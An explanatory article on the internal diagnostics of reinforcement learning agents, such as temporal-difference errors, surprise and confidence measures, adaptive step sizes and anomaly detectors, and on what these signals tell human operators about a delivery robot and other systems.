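# Explaining a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Diagnostics to Human Operators

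## What does a learning agent compute that its operator might need to know?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. It acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total. Engineers use it to train robots, game players, industrial controllers and language models. Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features in the introduction to *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook. The agent has to find good actions by trial and error, and the reward for an action may come long after it.

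Because of that delay, the agent needs a running estimate of how well it is doing. The methods described here compute one at every step, along with a measure of how wrong the previous estimate was. The learning procedure uses these numbers, and nobody designed them for people to read. They can still matter a great deal to the operator, the person who supervises, teaches or may overrule the agent without having built it. A diagnostic is any number the agent computes about its own predictions, learning or situation, as distinct from the action it takes.

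### A robot with a parcel

For example, a robot might carry parcels through an office building, reading its sensors and making a move every few seconds. Its *state* at each step consists of its location, its sensor readings and whether it is carrying a parcel. Its *actions* are to go ahead, turn left, turn right or wait. After each action it receives a *reward*, which the task's designers have set at 20 for delivering a parcel, −5 for hitting something and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

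The *discount*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered on the next step counts for the full 20, one delivered a step later for 18, and one delivered ten steps later for about 7. According to *General Value Function Networks* (2018), the agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps for a discount of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

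The *value* of a state, V(s), is the agent's prediction of the total future reward from that state if it follows its policy, with later rewards discounted:

V(s) ≈ expected total of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the same prediction for taking one particular action first and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the robot reaches a junction where its Q-value for turning left is 10 and for turning right is 7. Its policy takes the higher number, so it turns left, and the value of the junction is 10. (Leaving collisions aside, 10 is what a certain delivery between seven and eight steps away would be worth.)

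A learned value is a forecast of future reward, so it can be wrong. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) emphasizes that a value is accurate to the extent that it matches the reward that would follow. In principle, an outsider could check the value against that reward, but the paper also points out that in practice one can rarely measure the error exactly.

### The value-prediction error

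The robot turns left and its camera picks up a stack of crates across the corridor. It has received no reward for this step, and it assigns the new state a value of only 5, about what a certain delivery fourteen steps away would be worth. The value-prediction error, also called the temporal-difference (TD) error, compares the old prediction with what has just come in:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the junction, s′ is the blocked corridor and r is the reward received between them. With V(s) = 10, r = 0, γ = 0.9 and V(s′) = 5, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5. If the earlier prediction had been correct, V(s′) would have been about 11.1, because delivery would have been one step nearer, and δ would have been zero.

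It is easy to attribute δ to the wrong step. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains that δ is the error in the prediction made at the earlier step, which the agent can compute only one step later, when it has seen the next reward and state. So the −5.5 appears while the robot is facing the crates, but it corrects the value of the junction.

Learning uses the error directly. The agent moves its old prediction a fraction of the way towards the new evidence:

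V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the *step size*. With α = 0.1, the junction's value falls from 10 to 9.45, and the Q-value for turning left also falls. A variant of δ uses Q-values throughout, r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), and the arithmetic is the same.

If the crates stay where they are, turning left is still worth 9.45 against 7 for turning right, so the robot turns left again on its next trip. If the other numbers don't change and the robot never explores, it turns left on eight trips in all. The error shrinks from −5.5 on the first trip to about −2.6 on the eighth, when the Q-value for turning left finally drops below 7, and on the ninth trip the robot turns right. Someone watching in the corridor would have seen eight identical failures and then a sudden change of behaviour, although the agent was learning on every trip, and fastest at the start. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka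 and Broekens, 2026) describes the same problem for people who teach robots: an agent often learns most when it appears to be failing.

Sutton and Barto illustrate temporal-difference errors (δ) with a commuter driving home. On leaving the office, the driver predicts a 30-minute trip. Rain raises the predicted total to 40, a clear highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck raises it back to 40, and the last stretch raises it to 43, which is the actual time. The successive errors are +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0 minutes. They add up to 13, the amount by which the first prediction fell short. (The sum is exact because nothing is discounted and the value function is not updated during the trip.) Each δ is therefore only part of the total error in the first prediction, and a person who sees one δ does not yet know how large that total will be.

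### Predicting things other than reward

Nothing in this machinery requires the predicted quantity to be reward. Sutton and colleagues replaced it with arbitrary signals and called the result a *general value function*: a learned prediction of the future total of any chosen signal. Their version had four settings, with separate ones for when a prediction ends and what counts at the end. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, use three:

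- the signal to add up, which the literature calls the *cumulant*
- the policy, meaning the behaviour on which the prediction is conditional
- the discount, which sets how far ahead the prediction reaches

For the delivery robot, the signal could be 1 whenever the bump sensor fires and 0 otherwise, the policy could be "drive straight ahead", and the discount could be 0.9. The prediction is then how much bumping into things to expect over the next ten steps or so if the robot keeps going straight.

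A person explaining the agent can say what the number means by reading its three settings, without interpreting a neural network. The settings don't explain why the agent arrived at 0.3 rather than 0.1. Kearney and colleagues note that the weights behind a prediction are readable when they apply directly to the sensor inputs, but not once the inputs have passed through a nonlinear transformation, as they do in most modern systems.

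Each general value function has its own δ, computed from the chosen signal instead of the reward, and an agent can have many of these functions. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, had a robot learn about two thousand predictions at once, over timescales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. A laptop updated all of them more than ten times a second, producing over 20,000 prediction errors a second. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, applied the method to a drinking-water treatment plant with 480 sensor values arriving every second, and found that continuing to update the predictions during operation worked better than freezing them after training. No operator could watch all this directly, so someone has to choose which numbers to show and in what form.

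### "Why did you turn left?" and "Is your prediction failing?"

Most work on explaining reinforcement learning is about what the agent does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain: the policy as a whole, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. It has no separate category for explaining how well the agent's own predictions are working.

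If an operator asked the delivery robot about a single action, such as why it turned left, the robot would answer that left had a Q-value of 10 and right a Q-value of 7. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) makes such answers easier to follow by converting Q-values into probabilities of success, so that a robot can justify a move by its estimated chance of reaching the goal.

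Answering "Is your prediction failing?" requires δ, because an agent's choice can be sound even when its prediction is wrong. At the junction, going left was sound given the Q-values, but the Q-values were out of date. If the right-hand corridor had been worth only 2, left would have been the better choice even with the crates in the way, and δ would still have been −5.5. An explanation of an action takes the agent's predictions as given, so it reads just as fluently when those predictions are bad. This seems to me the best reason for giving operators diagnostics as well as explanations.

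### Assessing a signal and passing it on

Besides driving the learning rule, a δ of −5.5 could feed into the agent's own decisions, for instance by making the robot slow down, or it could be reported to a person. Kearney and colleagues call it *introspective explanation* when an agent analyses and evaluates its own internal signals, and *exteroceptive explanation* when it communicates them to others. "Introspective" here means only that one part of the program reads numbers that another part has produced, not that the agent is aware.

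Kearney and colleagues point out that agents calculate the temporal-difference error, δ, to improve their estimates, but often don't include it in the inputs they use to choose actions. They propose that agents also track how variable their estimates are, how surprising an error is compared with past errors, and how their step sizes change, which can expose a failing sensor.

They also argue that an agent must be able to explain a decision to itself before it explains it to anyone else. This is too strong as a technical claim. A logging script can display δ even if the agent doesn't use it, and a robot can brake when its estimates become unreliable without telling anyone why. The claim is more reasonable as advice about choosing what to show operators, because raw errors are full of sensor noise and the ordinary mistakes of predictions that have only just begun to learn, and something has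 to filter those out before a person sees them.

### Who the operators are

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) counts system operators among the users of an AI system, separately from its developers, and says that users need help deciding whether and how to act on the system's outputs. The kind of help they need depends on their job.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes AI assistants for the control-room staff who run power grids, railways and air traffic. Some assistants recommend an action, which the operator accepts or rejects. GridOptions, a tool in use in a grid control room, instead lays out evidence for and against a range of options. When the agent acts by itself, the operator is only a supervisor who can monitor, interrupt, override or reclaim control, a role that *Resilience Meets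 Autonomy* (2026) calls "human-on-the-loop". Timing is this operator's main problem, because an alarm that arrives after the agent has acted is of little use. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that one proposal for power grids therefore has the agent send its alarm in advance when confidence in an action is low.

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, assumes that people who teach robots have some expertise in the task but need none in robotics, machine learning or teaching. For *Teaching is a Process* (2026), Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. The 204 answers included giving feedback, correcting a movement, demonstrating the task and supplying information, such as a map of the furniture. Some people chose to leave the robot alone. That is sensible if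 the robot is still learning but not if it is stuck, and the delivery robot's eight blocked trips show that an operator may struggle to tell the difference from behaviour alone.

The user of a powered prosthesis has far less time. *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch* (Edwards, Hebert and Pilarski, 2016) describes a robotic arm with five joints, of which the user can move only one at a time. For each joint, a general value function predicted whether the joint would move over roughly the next half second (the discount was 0.9, with 20 updates a second). Further predictions let the arm switch joints by itself, and the user then had to accept the switch or undo it. Moving the new joint strengthened the prediction behind the switch, and going back to the old joint weakened it, so a user who misreads what the arm is doing can train it wrongly. Kearney and colleagues report that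 people who worked with such systems consistently distrusted them when the predictions stayed hidden. The evidence is limited, though, and Edwards and colleagues ran their experiments with able-bodied people.

Training engineers are operators when they run or adapt an agent that others built. The ten practitioners interviewed for *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) worked in areas including recommender systems, games, a wind farm and autonomous driving. Training engineers make decisions about the agent's next version as much as its next move, because they decide whether to let training continue, change it or deploy the result. Learning can also continue after deployment. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a fleet of 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea, and kept updating the shared policy from the robots' experience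 and occasional human interventions. The reward was 1 for a successful finish and 0 otherwise, so a value in that system is close to an estimated chance of success, discounted for delay.

Developers already use learned values to monitor robots and detect failures. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from camera images and a written instruction, using 2,792 recorded attempts at 35 tasks. Some models that tracked forward progress well responded poorly when the task was going backwards. In the failures the paper illustrates, the predicted value rises while a recording plays in reverse, or recovers after the robot has tried and failed to correct a mistake, so an engineer watching the value would think the robot was doing fine.

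## What does a value-prediction error reveal, and what does it leave open?

Crates in the corridor caused the delivery robot's error of −5.5 at the junction. An operator who saw only the number could not have identified the cause, because at least five different situations produce the same error. In every row of this table, the robot predicts 10 at the junction, receives no reward and then predicts 5.

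| Cause | What has happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished learning | The robot has made only three trips, and the 10 was an early guess. | More trips |
| Random rewards | On half of all trips someone meets the robot near the junction and takes the parcel. On the other half it has a long drive. The 10 is a correct average. | Nothing |
| A changed world | The corridor was clear for months, and this morning someone left crates in it. | Moving the crates, or time to relearn |
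| A faulty sensor | The corridor is clear, but a smear on the camera lens looks like crates. | Cleaning the lens |
| A wrong prediction at the next state | The corridor is clear and the camera works, but a few unlucky trips have left the corridor's value at 5 instead of 11.1. | More trips down that corridor |

In the last case the learning rule briefly does damage. The junction's 10 was correct, and the update lowers it to 9.45.

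Watching δ over many trips narrows the list of possible causes. If the rewards are random, lucky trips produce errors of +5.5 (where the next state is worth about 17.2), and the errors average out to zero without shrinking. Errors from unfinished learning shrink from trip to trip. A change in the world produces a quiet period followed by a run of errors with the same sign. A smeared lens produces the same pattern, and further δ readings may never distinguish the two, because all the robot's information about the corridor comes through its camera. To tell them apart, someone has to go and look, or the robot needs a second sensor.

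### When the error is zero

A small δ is even easier to misread, because two wrong predictions can be consistent with each other. Suppose V(s) = 9, V(s′) = 10, γ = 0.9 and the reward is 0. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. But if no reward ever arrives from s′ onward, both true values are 0, so the predictions are 9 and 10 too high. δ measures whether two neighbouring predictions agree, and the only outside evidence it includes is one step's reward.

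Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, use a two-state example with the same structure and give the general relation behind it. Write Δ for the *value error*, the amount by which a predicted value exceeds the true one. Then, averaging over everything that can happen next:

average δ = γ × average Δ(s′) − Δ(s)

(They define the error with the opposite sign, which makes no difference here.) In the dead-end example, this is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. In the last row of the table, the junction's value error is 0 and the corridor's is 5 − 11.1 = −6.1, so δ is 0.9 × −6.1, or about −5.5. δ appears as a correction to the junction's value, although the corridor's value is the one that is wrong.

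A robot that keeps driving into the dead end will correct its value estimates. If it values the end of the dead end at 0, its next error is −10, so the value of s′ starts to fall and δ at s then turns negative. This correction doesn't happen if the agent never goes on from s′, or if it learns from a fixed log that stops there. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average error is zero for every state and action, every value is correct. They also show that if the data lack steps that matter, infinitely many wrong sets of values can have zero error on the remaining data.

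Value errors can also cancel in δ when no data are missing. With γ = 0.99, the average size of δ is only 0.01 if every value is exactly 1 too high, but about 1 if each value is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, even though both sets of values are equally inaccurate. At this discount, an average δ size of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training value functions for five simulated walking robots. They estimated the true values by running the policy. One training method adjusted the values to make δ as small as possible. Another repeatedly moved each prediction towards a target that it held fixed for a while. On the humanoid robot with the noisiest data, the first method ended with a mean squared δ of 0.07 and the second with 484. However, the first method's values were less accurate,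 with an error of 63% of the average true value, compared with 10% for the second.

A falling average δ is still reasonable evidence that one agent's values are improving on the routes it takes. The delivery robot's learning rule resembles the second method, since it changes only the earlier prediction. Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two kinds of error when they looked at one training method at a time, on data from the policy itself. But average δ is a poor way to compare two agents, and it provides no evidence about places the agent hasn't been.

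### Unexpected demon error

Raw errors are also hard to monitor. They fluctuate from step to step, and an error that is routine for one prediction may be alarming for another. White's doctoral thesis, *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge* (2015), defines a measure of surprise that deals with both problems. It is called *unexpected demon error* (UDE) because White calls each learner of a general value function a "demon".

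The first step is to average recent errors, letting old ones fade:

δ̄ ← (1 − β)δ̄ + βδ

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how fast they fade (White used ten times the learning rule's step size). Errors of both signs cancel in this average, while a persistent error in one direction does not. The second step is to divide by the usual spread, the standard deviation of all errors since the start. That removes the units, so a light prediction and a battery prediction become comparable. Finally, White adds a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero and ignores the sign, because a surprise in either direction counts equally:

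UDE = | δ̄ / (√var(δ) + ε) |

If a stream of errors alternates between +5 and −5, the average is 0, the spread is 5 and the score is about 0 (with β = 0.1 it hovers around 0.05). If a second stream averages −2 with a spread of 0.5, the score is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The errors in the second stream are less than half as large, but nearly all of them are negative because the outcome keeps falling short of the prediction. An operator who watched only the size of δ would worry about the first stream instead of the second.

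The score of 4 assumes that the spread stays at 0.5, but a recent shift in the errors increases it. Suppose the first 1,000 errors averaged 0 with a spread of 0.5, and the next 1,000 average −2. By the end, the overall spread has grown to about 1.1 and the score has dropped to 1.8, although the recent errors still average −2. White acknowledges that the score falls both when the error goes away and when it lasts long enough to become normal. A falling score therefore doesn't prove recovery, and a display that shows the score should also show δ̄.

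White first computed the score on a log from a wheeled robot that drove around a pen and predicted its light sensor readings over roughly the next eight seconds. After more than an hour of learning, the predictions were good and the score was low. Then the robot stalled in front of a light source. The prediction dipped, because the robot would normally have driven past, but the reading stayed at its maximum. The score rose sharply and began to fall only as the prediction adjusted to the new situation.

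In a second experiment, a small robot learned to predict how soon it would bump into something if it drove forward and how much battery current it would draw if it turned on the spot. After several minutes, White paused it and put a five-pound weight in its cargo bay. The score for the bump prediction barely changed, but the score for the battery-current prediction jumped. White had programmed the robot to practise the behaviour with the higher score whenever that score exceeded 0.2, so it kept turning until its prediction was accurate again and then went back to normal.

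White repeated the experiment several times, varying the lighting and the camera's position. The threshold of 0.2 was chosen by trial and error, so there is no reason to expect it to suit another robot. The score correctly identified the prediction that had failed, but it did not show that a weight was the cause, since a failing battery might have produced much the same score.

*Representation and General Value Functions* (Sherstan, 2020) describes a larger test on a prosthetic arm with 17 powered degrees of freedom. An experimenter pushed the arm out of its resting position 21 times in about 20 minutes while an agent predicted each of the 3,520 bits in the arm's data packets. Some of the velocity bits flickered constantly, but their surprise scores rose significantly only when someone pushed the arm, so the scores filtered out routine changes that an operator doesn't need to see.

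Another layer of the system learned to predict the surprise scores. Its predictions stayed high for the bits that responded to every push and hardly depended on what the arm was doing, so they showed which signals were often surprising but did not forecast the next push. Sherstan suggests that a robot could learn to avoid damage by predicting surprise, but the experiment did not test this.

### Variance as a measure of confidence

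UDE is high when errors are unusual. An operator may also want to know how far the outcome could stray from the prediction when nothing unusual is going on. One answer is the variance of the *return*, the discounted total of rewards that actually follows. Sherstan derives a way of learning it from δ. If G is the return from the present state and G′ the return from the next one, the shortfall or surplus splits into the part that has already appeared and the part still to come:

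G − V(s) = δ + γ(G′ − V(s′))

Square both sides and take the average. If the values are correct, the cross term averages to zero, which leaves:

variance(s) = average of [δ² + γ² × variance(s′)]

The variance of the return has the same form as an ordinary value, with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount, so a second general value function can learn it. An older method learns the average of the squared return and subtracts the square of the value. In Sherstan's simulations, the new method did at least as well in general and behaved better early in learning, before the value estimates had settled. Errors in the value estimates still cause errors in the variance estimate.

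The variance describes how much outcomes differ, not whether the prediction is right. In the table's second row, the outcomes differ a lot and the prediction of 10 is correct. Variance can still matter to an operator choosing between policies. Sherstan gives the example of two ways of driving with the same expected return, one sedate and reliable, the other fast with occasional accidents.

In *Introspective Agents*, Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016) argue that an agent needs several measures of confidence, and illustrate this with a simulated robot on a three-by-three grid. The robot predicts the colour of the wall in each of four directions. The top wall's colour varies greatly, while the other walls' colours vary little or not at all. The robot prefers to move up and left. Two additional general value functions track how often it has made each move and the squared error it should expect.

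In the top-left corner it has plenty of experience of both nearby walls, yet its expected error is high for the top wall and low for the left one. Elsewhere the expected error is high simply because the robot has rarely been there. The visit count separates these cases, and the error alone does not. (The example is only an illustration, since the robot had no task in which better confidence could have led to better decisions.)

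In a later experiment in Sherstan's thesis, a person used a joystick to steer a real robotic arm through a series of waypoints. At a fork, the person always turned left for about the first 4,200 steps, then chose freely between left and right. After that change, the predicted shoulder position near the fork tended towards the middle, between the two directions the person might take. This kind of prediction is an average, so it may not match any possible outcome.

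The learned forecast of squared error rose before the arm reached the fork, whereas UDE spiked only when the person began to turn. The forecast is therefore the better signal for someone who wants advance notice. But more training would not have lowered the forecast, because nothing in the agent's inputs indicated which way the person would go.

The main weakness of variance as a measure of confidence is that, as Sherstan points out, it combines the effects of too little data, an inaccurate model and real randomness, which call for different responses. *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* adds that certainty alone does not distinguish a prediction the agent has just started learning from one that is simply poor.

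Sherstan also lists some cruder but useful checks, such as whether a prediction lies within the normal range of its signal. The delivery robot earns at most 20 for a parcel, so a value of 35 for a single delivery is wrong even if δ is zero.

### Is there anything left to learn?

An operator deciding whether to leave a robot alone needs to know if its errors are still teaching it anything. White proposes a measure for this called RUPEE, short for "recent unsigned projected error estimate". It uses *features*, the numbers that describe a situation to the learning algorithm, and keeps a running average of δ multiplied by a fading record e of which features have recently been active:

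RUPEE = √| h · average(δe) |

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results, and h is a second set of weights, estimated alongside the prediction. The products cancel and the measure goes to zero if the errors are pure noise, but not if δ is regularly negative when a particular feature is active. In that case, the agent can still improve by adjusting that feature's weight.

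To check this against real accuracy, White had a robot interrupt its learning, repeat one action for 50 steps (five seconds) and compare the result with its prediction. These tests took about half of a 6.7-hour run. White then replayed the log and reversed the sign of every learned weight halfway through, making the predictions the opposite of what the agent had learned. Across 245 predictions, RUPEE and the measured error rose sharply at the same time and then followed similar curves. With RUPEE in place of the tests, the same robot could learn 2,500 predictions about 300 different policies in six hours.

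White expects RUPEE to approach zero with enough data, but the actual prediction error probably never will, partly because the features don't capture everything that matters about the robot's surroundings. When RUPEE levels off near zero, the agent has learned about as much as its inputs allow, but its prediction may still be bad. A person who reads "learning complete" on a screen is likely to assume the prediction is good.

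A simpler candidate is the size of the changes to the agent's weights. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) explains why this fails for a learner with a fixed step size. Such a learner never stops adjusting to noise, so its weights keep changing even when it gains no information. By this measure, the robot in the table's second row would appear to learn on every trip while learning nothing.

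### Step sizes that expose a faulty sensor

The remedy is to let the step sizes adapt. An algorithm called TIDBD (temporal-difference incremental delta-bar-delta) gives each feature its own step size. The step size grows when successive updates move the feature's weight in the same direction, since one larger step could have replaced them, and shrinks when they move it in opposite directions. The step sizes then also serve as a diagnostic, because noise should drive them down and a lasting change that calls for correction should drive them up.

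In *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta* (2020), Günther, Ady and colleagues tried this on data from a robot arm with many sensors as it alternated between rest and movement. They first compared TIDBD with ordinary temporal-difference learning, whose fixed step sizes they had tuned through an extensive search. The errors were comparable, though slightly lower with the best fixed step sizes on that data, so an engineer can have the extra diagnostic with little loss of accuracy.

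Günther and colleagues then looked at sensor failures. They explain that a stuck sensor typically gives a constant reading with a little noise, while a broken one gives noise with a high variance. The step sizes could be used both to detect and to characterize such failures, which a single δ does not allow. But the step sizes might not detect the smeared lens, because a smear that looks like crates produces a plausible reading, without the distinctive statistics of a stuck or broken sensor. Whoever reads the output also has to relate the step sizes to sensors, because each step size belongs to one of the 30,000 features the agent computed from the sensor readings.

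### Accurate predictions that are no use

So far the aim has been to find out whether a prediction is correct. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) argue in *What's a good prediction?* that this can be the wrong aim, because a prediction's accuracy does not determine whether it is useful.

Suppose the delivery robot runs into a wall ten times in 1,000 steps and stays in contact for 20 steps each time. A predictor that repeats the last bump reading is wrong on only 20 of the 1,000 steps, at the start and end of each contact, but it never gives warning of a collision. A second predictor forecasts all ten collisions, along with 40 that don't happen. It is wrong twice as often, but it is the only one that could help someone stop the robot in time.

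Kearney, Koop and Pilarski construct a similar case from a signal that switches between 0 and 1. One estimate copies the signal's last value, and the other rises and falls ahead of the signal but doesn't match the correct prediction exactly. The estimate that copies the last value has the lower total error.

They then ran an experiment in the video game Minecraft, where an agent in a walled pen of 30 by 30 blocks learned to predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One version of the prediction used 100 randomly chosen pixels of the agent's view. The other had a single input that was always on, so it could not tell situations apart and followed what the agent had just felt. Over 250,000 steps, averaged across 30 runs, the single-input version accumulated less error as measured by RUPEE.

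The agent also learned to predict whether it would touch a wall after turning left or right, using the first prediction as its signal. When that signal came from the single-input version, the agent kept predicting a wall to its left while it was turning away from that wall. RUPEE gave little sign of this error because it was only slightly higher for the faulty prediction than for the predictions that worked.

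The Minecraft result supports the argument less than it first appears to. RUPEE measures how much error an agent could still remove given its inputs, and with one constant input there is very little to remove. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski acknowledge that a low RUPEE does not imply accuracy, and the pixel-based version anticipated contact more closely. So the claim that a truly accurate prediction can be useless rests mostly on the constructed signal. It is still a good claim, because an average error counts every step equally and an operator may care about only a few.

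They propose looking inside the learner and dividing the size of each weight by its step size. The result is large for a feature that contributes a lot and has settled down. This ratio separated the good touch prediction from the bad one, which step sizes alone did not do. Step sizes alone did separate good from bad for the left and right predictions. The bad ones kept an average step size of about 0.25, while the step sizes of the good ones shrank during learning.

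The test took place in one simple room where the researchers already knew which predictions were good. Even if a feature is relevant and stable, the warning may come too late for a person to act on it.

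## What does an anomaly alarm mean, and how often is it right?

An agent's prediction errors can reveal a surprise, but only in the things it predicts. An *anomaly detector*, usually a separate program, scores how far the agent's current observations, or the effects of its actions, differ from those in training. Researchers also call this *out-of-distribution detection*, because they treat the training data as a sample from a probability distribution and look for cases that probably don't come from it.

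*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) explains that an agent needs the extra program because a plain reinforcement learning algorithm returns an action for any input, however strange, and nothing in its output shows that the input is new.

### From training runs to an alarm

To build a detector, engineers record runs in which the trained agent works normally and fit a statistical model to most of them. The model scores each step of a new run, with higher scores for steps that look less like the recorded ones. The engineers then score the remaining normal runs and use those scores to choose a threshold. Any later score above the threshold raises an alarm.

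Suppose the delivery robot normally covers 50 cm when it drives ahead, and its detector predicts that distance and scores each step by the squared error. A step of 49 cm scores 1. On a freshly waxed floor the wheels slip, the robot covers only 38 cm, and the step scores 144. In the runs that the engineers held back, 95% of the scores are below 9 and the highest is 30.

With a threshold of 9, about 5% of normal steps will raise an alarm. With a threshold of 30, no step in those runs would have raised one, but the detector would also miss a 5 cm slip, which scores 25. We can't tell from the data which threshold is better, because that depends on how harmful a missed slip is compared with a needless alarm.

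### False-alarm rate, delay and AUROC

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases in which a detector raises an alarm. Whether a "case" is a single step or a whole run makes a large difference. If the robot acts every three seconds, a rate of 5% per step means about one false alarm a minute. For only 2% of normal 500-step runs to contain a false alarm, the rate per step would have to be about 1 in 25,000 if false alarms occurred independently. They tend to come in bursts, so the real requirement is looser. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) tested detectors that raised alarms on roughly 10% of normal steps. Danesh and Fern judged this rate too high for practical use and called for an improvement of orders of magnitude.

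*Detection delay* is the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm after it.

Research papers most often report *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, it is useful to an engineer comparing detectors but not to someone who has just heard an alarm. If every normal step scores below 20 and every anomalous step scores 25, AUROC is 1, but a detector with a threshold of 30 never raises an alarm.

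An operator needs the false-alarm rate, the delay and the share of anomalies that the detector catches, all at the threshold in use.

### Corrupted observations and changed dynamics

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of anomaly. A *sensory* anomaly, such as a smear on the robot's lens, changes what the agent observes but not how the environment works. A *semantic* anomaly, such as the floor wax, changes the dynamics, meaning what happens after an action.

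Even when sensors and dynamics are normal, the agent may be in a state it rarely visited in training. For example, the robot might take the lift to the fourth floor by mistake while its camera and wheels work normally. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes these unfamiliar states from changed environments and notes that a method designed to detect changed dynamics can miss them.

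The operator would respond differently in each case, by cleaning the lens, slowing the robot down or fetching it from upstairs. But a typical detector combines everything into one score, so the operator can't tell from the alarm which response is needed.

Changed dynamics are also harder to detect than sensor faults. Danesh and Fern used seven simulated environments with four kinds of sensor fault and four changes to the dynamics, such as wind and altered gravity. Averaged over four prediction methods, AUROC ranged across environments from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. They left out anomalies that make the agent crash at once, because those are trivial to detect and leave no time for a warning.

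### Predicting the next state or summarizing the last few

One common design predicts what each action will do. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, train five neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network is trained on a different random resample of the data and outputs a range of possible outcomes. Their detector, PEDM ("probabilistic ensemble dynamics model"), draws 200 predictions from each network and compares all 1,000 with the actual next state. In one common version, the anomaly score is the distance from the actual state to the closest prediction. If the floor was sometimes slippery in training, some predictions will include a slip, so a slip will score low.

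PEDM evaluates each step separately. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that a smudge on a camera lens causes a run of related errors, each of which may be too small to stand out. To imitate this, they added noise to an agent's observations from the start, then partway through made each noise value depend on earlier ones while keeping the amount of noise the same. PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59 on these tests, not much better than guessing.

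Their own detector, DEXTER, averaged 0.83. It takes the last ten readings of each sensor and computes hundreds of statistics from them, such as the median, the number of peaks and how strongly each reading resembles the one before. An *isolation forest* then scores these statistics. It is a set of decision trees that split the data at random until every point is alone, and an unusual point needs few splits. A version called DEXTER+C adds up the scores over time and sets its threshold so that only a chosen share of normal runs, 1% in the paper, raises an alarm. This false-alarm rate is per run, which is much easier for an operator to interpret than a rate per step.

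DEXTER is slower than PEDM to detect sudden, large changes. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a version of PEDM that adds up its scores detected severe changes within about 3 steps on average, while DEXTER+C took 50 or more. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two designs.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's statistics with just two. The first is the mean of the last ten readings. The second is the similarity between the newest reading and the other nine:

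similarity = s × exp(−d / σ²)

Here d is the sum of the nine squared differences, and s and σ are settings. If all ten speed readings are 1.0, then d = 0 and the similarity is at its maximum. If the newest reading jumps to 2.0, d rises to 9 and the similarity drops, but the mean rises only to 1.1. If all ten readings are 2.0, the similarity is back at its maximum, but the mean has doubled. The similarity therefore responds to a sudden jump, while the mean responds to a lasting shift.

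On 24 tests with patterned noise, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 and tied in one. It trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER. But DEEDEE's two statistics were not enough for severe changes to a simulated reaching arm, where it never scored above 0.72, while PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in four of five cases.

### Easy to spot or late to alarm

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, using a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs per anomaly. Each test run lasted at most 500 steps and the anomaly began at step 166, so a delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

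| Anomaly | Best AUROC | Average delay of that detector (steps) | Shortest average delay of any detector (its AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all readings | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.999) |
| Readings dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 (0.998) |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0 | 0 (0.999) |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0 | 0 (0.981) |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 | 45 | 32 (0.889) |
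| All movements too large | 0.927 | 297 | 27 (0.899) |
| Movements growing gradually | 0.869 | 326 | 81 (0.799) |
| Readings arriving late | 0.697 | 323 | 73 (0.533) |
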